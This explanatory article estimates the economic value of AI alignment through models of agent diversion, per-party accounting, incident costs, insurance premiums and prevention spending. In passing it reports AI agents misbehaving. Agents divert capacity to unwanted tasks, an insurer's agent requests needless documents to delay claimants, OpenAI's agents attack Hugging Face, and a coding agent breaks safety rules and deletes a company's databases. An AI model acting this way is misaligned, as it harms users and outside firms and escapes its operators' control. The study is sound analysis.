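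Prices affect how much the agent diverts. If agents at every firm divert more, employees have less useful AI to work with, so firms want fewer employees and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes useful AI work more profitable, which gives the agents a reason to do more of it. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, halving the useful capacity reduces output by 13%. One more unit of useful capacity then becomes 59% more valuable at the old wage and 74% more valuable after wages fall. Prices therefore add to the agent's restraint, but much of that restraint comes from the scarcity of useful capacity and would exist without them.

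This discipline weakens if diversion can cause a disaster that affects every firm. Pinter points to the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 as a case of agents harming an outside company. In the model, the chance of a common loss is

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

where X is the total capacity diverted across all firms and ξ is how sensitive the risk is to it. The loss destroys income but leaves the agents' scores intact. As diversion rises, agents expect less of the profit to survive, so useful work becomes less attractive to them and they divert even more.

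The same agents and technology can then settle into very different outcomes, depending on what the agents expect each other to do:

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | About 3% | About 87% |
| Chance of a common loss | About 14% | About 99% |
| Output before any loss, compared with no diversion | About 99% | About two-thirds |

(There is a third outcome, with about 35% diverted, but small errors in the agents' expectations would move them away from it.)

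These values are extreme because the common loss destroys 99% of output. For more realistic values, Pinter asked four AI models, three times each, about a hypothetical population of 10,000 software firms. Their central answers imply a single outcome in which agents divert 1.0% to 6.6% of capacity and the chance of a common loss is 0.1% to 1.3% a year. This is weak evidence, since the low diversion mostly repeats what the AI models assumed, and nobody has shown that their estimates of how often AI misbehaves are reliable. The models also supplied 36 scenarios, two of which gave loss probabilities of about 68% and 83%.

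Even with little diversion, firms may buy too much AI. An owner considers how its own agent will use extra capacity, but ignores how everyone's purchases affect wages and the common risk. In one example, owners buy capacity until the private benefit of another unit equals its cost, which is 0.200 on the model's scale. That unit's benefit to society is 0.141, and people would be best off with 14% less capacity.

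That result can reverse in an economy with two industries. If electronics companies buy more AI, they produce more devices, and software becomes scarcer and more expensive relative to devices. Agents at software firms then have more reason to do useful work. In Pinter's example, this reduces total diversion enough to make the extra AI worthwhile for society.

Pinter also considers owners who pay for checks that make the unwanted task less rewarding, as the insurer pays for audits. If every firm checks more, useful work expands and wages rise, which makes useful work less profitable and removes part of the benefit, so people aren't always better off. But in the model, they do gain if all firms move a little of their spending from AI capacity to checking, because diversion falls without a loss of useful output.

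### A separate figure for each party

Neither theory covers misbehaviour that makes money for the operator. Accidents are a cost to Tsoy's firms, and in Pinter's model diversion takes capacity away from profitable work. The insurer's agent, however, benefited the insurer when it asked for documents it didn't need. An agent that valued the insurer's profit would have more reason to do this, and competition might spread the practice, because honest insurers would have higher costs.

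Suppose the insurer replaces that agent with a better-aligned version. With invented figures, the monthly gains and losses might be:

| Party | What changes | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Charges more for the better version | +$5,000 |
| Insurer | Pays $80,000 more in valid claims and $5,000 more for the model, but saves $15,000 on complaints | −$70,000 |
| Claimants | Receive the $80,000 and avoid wasted time and worry worth $20,000 | +$100,000 |
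| Third parties | A public complaints service handles fewer cases | +$10,000 |
| Total | | +$45,000 |

The claims and the higher price are transfers from one party to another, so they cancel out in the total. The $45,000 consists of savings on complaints, claimants' time and worry, and the public service. An analyst who added the developer's $5,000 of revenue to the claimants' $100,000 and left out the insurer would get $105,000, more than double the true figure. The developer's gain is also what it receives before subtracting the cost of its alignment work.

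A law can change who has a reason to pay for alignment. Suppose a regulator that discovers the unnecessary requests fines an insurer $2 million. If the chance of discovery is 3.5% each month, the expected monthly fine is $70,000, which equals the insurer's loss from switching to the better-aligned version. If the chance is any higher, the insurer saves money by switching. The fine is another transfer, so the total is still $45,000, apart from the cost of enforcement.

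An estimate of the value of alignment should therefore report each party's gain or loss before giving a total, and show the transfers between them. It should also report how many users suffer serious harm, because an average can hide these cases.

An accounting of the GPT-4o update would list a short-term rise in return visits for the developer, less the unknown cost of the backlash. For users, it would list higher satisfaction for many and severe harm to an unknown number. The third parties affected would include the families of those harmed. OpenAI's test measured only the benefits.

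## Turning the measurements into a money figure

Suppose the insurer has run two matched versions of its newer model, one weakly aligned and one strongly aligned, on 10,000 claims each. It then multiplies each difference between the versions by the money value of one unit and adds up the products.

| What the insurer counts | Weakly aligned | Strongly aligned | Value of each | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
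| Clean successes | 8,000 (80%) | 8,800 (88%) | $5 of rework avoided | +$4,000 |
| Claims that a person reviews for any reason | 4,000 (40%) | 2,500 (25%) | $4 of staff time | +$6,000 |
| Serious incidents | 9 | 3 | $7,000 | +$42,000 |
| Legitimate claims declined | 100 (1%) | 300 (3%) | $10 | −$2,000 |
| Total | | | | +$50,000 |

The total is the direct effect of alignment on the newer model, before any difference in the developer's price. Incidents account for 84% of the total and are the component the insurer has measured least precisely.

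If incidents are independent, the variance of a count is roughly the count itself. The 95% confidence interval for the fall in incidents is therefore

6 ± 1.96 × √(9 + 3)

which runs from a rise of 0.8 to a fall of 12.8. At $7,000 each, and with the other three rows unchanged, the total runs from about $2,500 to $97,500.

That range lies above zero only because the other rows add $8,000. It also assumes that every incident costs exactly $7,000. If the costs vary with a standard deviation as large as their average, the range widens and runs from a loss of about $17,000 to a gain of $117,000.

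Errors in the other rows matter much less. If the clean success rates came from audits of only 400 claims per version, that $4,000 gain could be between about $1,500 and $6,500. The insurer should therefore put any extra effort into measuring incidents. With the cost per incident fixed at $7,000, six months of data at the same rates would narrow the range for the total to between about $31,000 and $69,000.

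The insurer may not need a precise total to decide. If the developer charges $20,000 a month more for the strongly aligned version, the other rows cover $8,000 of that, so the version must prevent about 1.7 incidents a month for the insurer to break even. The insurer should also check that the $6,000 is an actual saving, because reviewers who stay on the payroll with nothing else to do still cost the same.

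### Double counting

The rows of the table overlap because the review rate affects how many incidents the insurer finds. Suppose both versions cause 20 serious incidents a month, and the insurer finds them only when someone reviews the claim. If it reviews 25% of claims from the strongly aligned version and 40% from the other, it finds about five incidents and eight incidents respectively. The strongly aligned version then appears to save $21,000 through fewer incidents, even though both versions cause the same number. The insurer has counted the lighter review twice, once as saved staff time and once as better behaviour. It can remove this error by scanning every claim from both versions for incidents, whether or not someone reviewed it.

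A wrongly declined claim also isn't a clean success, so the 200 extra refusals have already reduced the first row. If the $10 cost of a refusal includes the $5 of rework, the insurer has subtracted $1,000 twice. Double counting can also occur if better behaviour lowers the premium on the insurer's own policy against incidents. The insurer can then count the lower premium or the losses the policy would have paid, but not both.

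### What real incidents have cost

The $7,000 is invented, and public records offer little to replace it with. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, note that public incident databases rarely if ever give exact costs. The sums that do appear in the press measure very different things:

| Incident | Published sum | What the sum is |
|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot misdescribed a refund rule | C$812.02 | A tribunal's award |
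| Google's AI search summary invented a lawsuit against a solar company, Wolf River Electric | Over $110 million | Damages the company is seeking |
| Fraudsters used deepfakes of colleagues to get a payment from Arup, an engineering firm | $25.6 million | The money stolen |
| A coding agent deleted the databases of PocketOS, a software company | None found | |

The only award is a small one of C$812, reported in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026). Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving customer that he could claim a reduced fare after buying a full-price ticket. Barnes Law's *AI Liability In Business Contracts* (2026) explains that the tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, even though the correct rule appeared elsewhere on the site. The incident cost Air Canada more than the award, which leaves out staff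 time and any lost business.

Wolf River's figure is the amount it is demanding, and no court has accepted it. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, the company says it lost $25 million of sales in 2024. The article also lists Arup's loss as an AI error, but criminals caused that loss using AI as a tool, and better alignment of Arup's own models would not have stopped them.

The PocketOS case is closest to the insurer's problem. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that the agent broke safety rules and destroyed the data in nine seconds, and that the surviving copy was three months old. The agent may well have departed from its instructions, whereas Air Canada's chatbot may simply have been unable to get the rule right.

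An average of these sums would be useless to the insurer. It should build its own figure from its files by adding up the money it couldn't recover, the hours spent investigating, the compensation and the legal fees. It should expect to bear most of this cost itself. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes one large provider's new terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

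Sometimes the cost falls on a company that wasn't a customer. California sued OpenAI in November over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Agents Broke Out, and California Sent the Bill* (2026) points out that the hacked company pays for the clean-up.

### Losses too rare to average

Suppose there is a 2% chance each year that the insurer's agent sends thousands of customers' records to the wrong people, at a cost of $5 million. The expected loss is $100,000 a year, but no realistic trial would give an average close to that. A year-long trial would have a 98% chance of recording no such loss, and would otherwise most likely record $5 million, 50 times the expected loss.

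AI errors may be especially prone to this. According to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*, a bad email from an employee reaches one customer, while an AI system can repeat a mistake across the whole customer base before anyone notices. The insurer's nine incidents could be nine separate events or one fault repeated nine times, and a repeated fault could just as easily have caused 900 incidents.

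A range of scenarios is more honest than an average here. The insurer could ask its security and legal staff for low, central and high estimates of the yearly chance of the $5 million loss under each version:

| Scenario | Weakly aligned | Strongly aligned | Monthly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 0.5% | $0 |
| Central | 2% | 1% | $4,200 |
| High | 5% | 1% | $16,700 |

These are opinions, so the insurer should report them on a separate line and not add the central figure to the $50,000. They are still useful, because if the decision to buy is the same in all three scenarios, the insurer doesn't need to know which is right.

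### What insurance prices can add

The insurer can also ask an underwriter at another company (the person who decides whether to accept a risk and at what price) to quote for the same cover on each version of its agent. The difference between the quotes would be an estimate of what better behaviour saves.

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, write the premium as

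P = (1 + θ) × E[L] + λ × CVaR₉₅(L)

where E[L] is the expected loss, θ is a margin on it, CVaR₉₅ is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and λ is what the underwriter charges for bearing that risk. Take the central scenario, with θ at 0.2 and λ at 0.05. For the weakly aligned version, the expected loss is $100,000 and the worst 5% of years average $2 million, so the premium is $220,000. For the strongly aligned version, both parts halve and the premium is $110,000.

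The saving is about $9,200 a month, more than double the $4,200 fall in expected losses, because the underwriter also charges for the risk of a very bad year. An insurer that would buy the cover anyway should use the $9,200, while one that would carry the risk itself should use the $4,200 plus whatever it would pay to reduce the risk of a very bad year.

Underwriters have very little to base such quotes on. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that no closed claim histories exist for AI agents, so they tested their pricing method partly on simulated customers. Trout and colleagues propose using test results in place of claims data. Ordinary tests would estimate how often a system fails, and deliberate attempts to break it would estimate how severe the failures are. Some underwriters already do something similar. Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) reports that Armilla, a specialist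 underwriter, tests models before covering them and refuses to cover medical diagnostics and mental health uses.

Trout and colleagues also want underwriters to give discounts for better safeguards, citing discounts of up to 25% in cyber insurance and premium differences of up to about 40% in nuclear insurance. These figures come from other industries, and Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance. Unlike quotes on matched versions, a discount for safeguards wouldn't isolate alignment.

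A premium can also misstate one operator's risk. In the simulation by Xu and colleagues, charging every customer of a product the same price made low-risk customers overpay by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, while some financial firms received a hidden subsidy of up to $55,000.

#### Cover and exclusions

Most insured AI risk has no price of its own. Aon, a broker, estimates that more than 90% of it sits in policies that neither mention AI losses nor exclude them, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Underwriters call this silent cover, and some are now removing it. Since January 2026, standard American forms have let them exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The broadest form removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. Trout and colleagues report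 that regulators have approved over 80% of the exclusion forms filed, but insurers may not use the forms once they are approved. AIG told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to apply its exclusions, according to aicentral.

Other companies are selling explicit cover. Munich Re offers limits of up to $50 million for model errors. National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks* reports that Cowbell plans to start insuring small and medium-sized American businesses in January 2027 against agents that exceed their authority or misdirect payments. Those failures are similar to the insurer's serious incidents. Buyers still have to read the limits, because Infosecurity Magazine warns that a $5 million cyber policy might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim.

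*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It found that underwriters were specialising, with some emphasising declining model performance and others focusing on invented facts or deepfakes. But the study coded what companies say in public, which may differ from what the contracts would pay.

Shared models make all this harder to price. Suppose each of an underwriter's customers normally loses $20,000 a year, but a fault in a model they all use has a 1% chance of costing each of them $1 million instead. The average loss per customer is $29,800, and the standard deviation of that average stays near $97,500 however many customers the underwriter adds. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that ordinary policies exclude losses caused by faults in the developer's model. That may be sensible for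 underwriters, but it would remove much of the information about alignment from the price, because an underwriter has little reason to lower the premium for a better-behaved model if the policy doesn't cover the model's misbehavior.

Demand surveys don't fill the gap, because they measure interest in insurance. Over two-thirds of businesses surveyed by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for AI cover. Firms that had already suffered serious incidents tended to be more interested. If those firms are also the ones that buy, premiums will reflect higher risks than a typical business faces.

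### How much prevention to buy

Insurance moves a loss to someone else, while prevention stops it from happening. A model from cybersecurity, which Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb published in 2002, gives a rough guide to how much prevention is worth buying. A company chooses its spending z to maximise

[v − S(z, v)] × pℓ − z

where p is the chance of an attack, v is the chance that an attack succeeds without extra spending, S is that chance after spending z, and ℓ is the loss. For the insurer, an "attack" could be any claim that gives the agent a reason to break a rule.

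Gordon and Loeb assumed that each extra dollar of spending prevents less loss than the one before. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) recounts that they showed, for two families of S, that the best z is never more than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. The weakly aligned version causes $63,000 of incidents a month, so the limit would be about $23,200 a month.

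The best amount to spend is often lower. Suppose spending z on monitoring software reduces the monthly loss to $63,000 / (1 + z/$10,000), so the first $10,000 halves it. The insurer should spend about $15,100, which leaves $25,100 of losses. Another $1,000 would prevent only about $960 more in losses. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) derives a similar rule for companies that deploy AI. If the model's capability multiplied by the size of a breach loss is small enough, the best spending on AI-specific defence is zero. Above that point, the best spending rises with both capability and the amount of AI deployed.

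The 37% limit can fail when returns don't diminish. Suppose a human review always catches an incident before it does damage. Then all nine of the weakly aligned version's incidents must have come from the 6,000 claims that nobody reviewed. Each additional review would be equally useful, and reviewing all 6,000 claims would prevent the whole $63,000 at a cost of $24,000, slightly above the limit.

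Reviewing every claim raises the weakly aligned version's monthly earnings by $39,000, which shrinks the strongly aligned version's advantage from $50,000 to $11,000. If reviews caught only half of incidents, the extra checking would cost about as much as it saved, and the advantage would stay near $50,000. The insurer should compare the strongly aligned version with the weakly aligned one under the best checks it could reasonably use. Otherwise, it will credit alignment with savings that cheap supervision could have produced.

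Gordon and Loeb's model also covers only one asset in one period and ignores benefits that aren't financial, according to *'Context, Content, Process' Approach to Align Information Security Investments* (2015). Here, those benefits would include saving claimants time. The model assumes that attackers don't react to defenses. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) drops that assumption and finds that a company may rationally spend up to the full potential loss. Fraudulent claimants learn what gets past an agent, so the 37% limit is probably too low for fraud. The insurer could still justify paying more than $23,200 for an all-or-nothing improvement. For example, one that reliably saved $42,000 would be worth buying at $30,000.

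### Checking a published claim

Suppose the developer multiplies the insurer's result by twelve and advertises that its better-aligned model saves an insurer $600,000 a year. A buyer, journalist or regulator could ask seven questions about it:

1. What was the comparison model, and what checks did it have? Against the weakly aligned version with perfect review of every claim, the saving would be $132,000.
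2. Were the two models equally capable, and has the developer published the test results?
3. What is the denominator: claims, actions or hours? A bare percentage fall could describe a drop from three incidents to one.
4. How did the insurer find the incidents, and did it search both versions' claims in the same way?
5. How wide is the interval? One month's incident counts put the yearly saving anywhere between about $30,000 and $1.17 million, even if each incident costs exactly $7,000.
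6. Whose money is it? The $600,000 is the insurer's gain alone, before it pays more for the model.
7. Who paid for the study, and could they have kept a bad result private? A plan published before the trial, with the main outcome named, is better protection than a statement that the researchers were independent.
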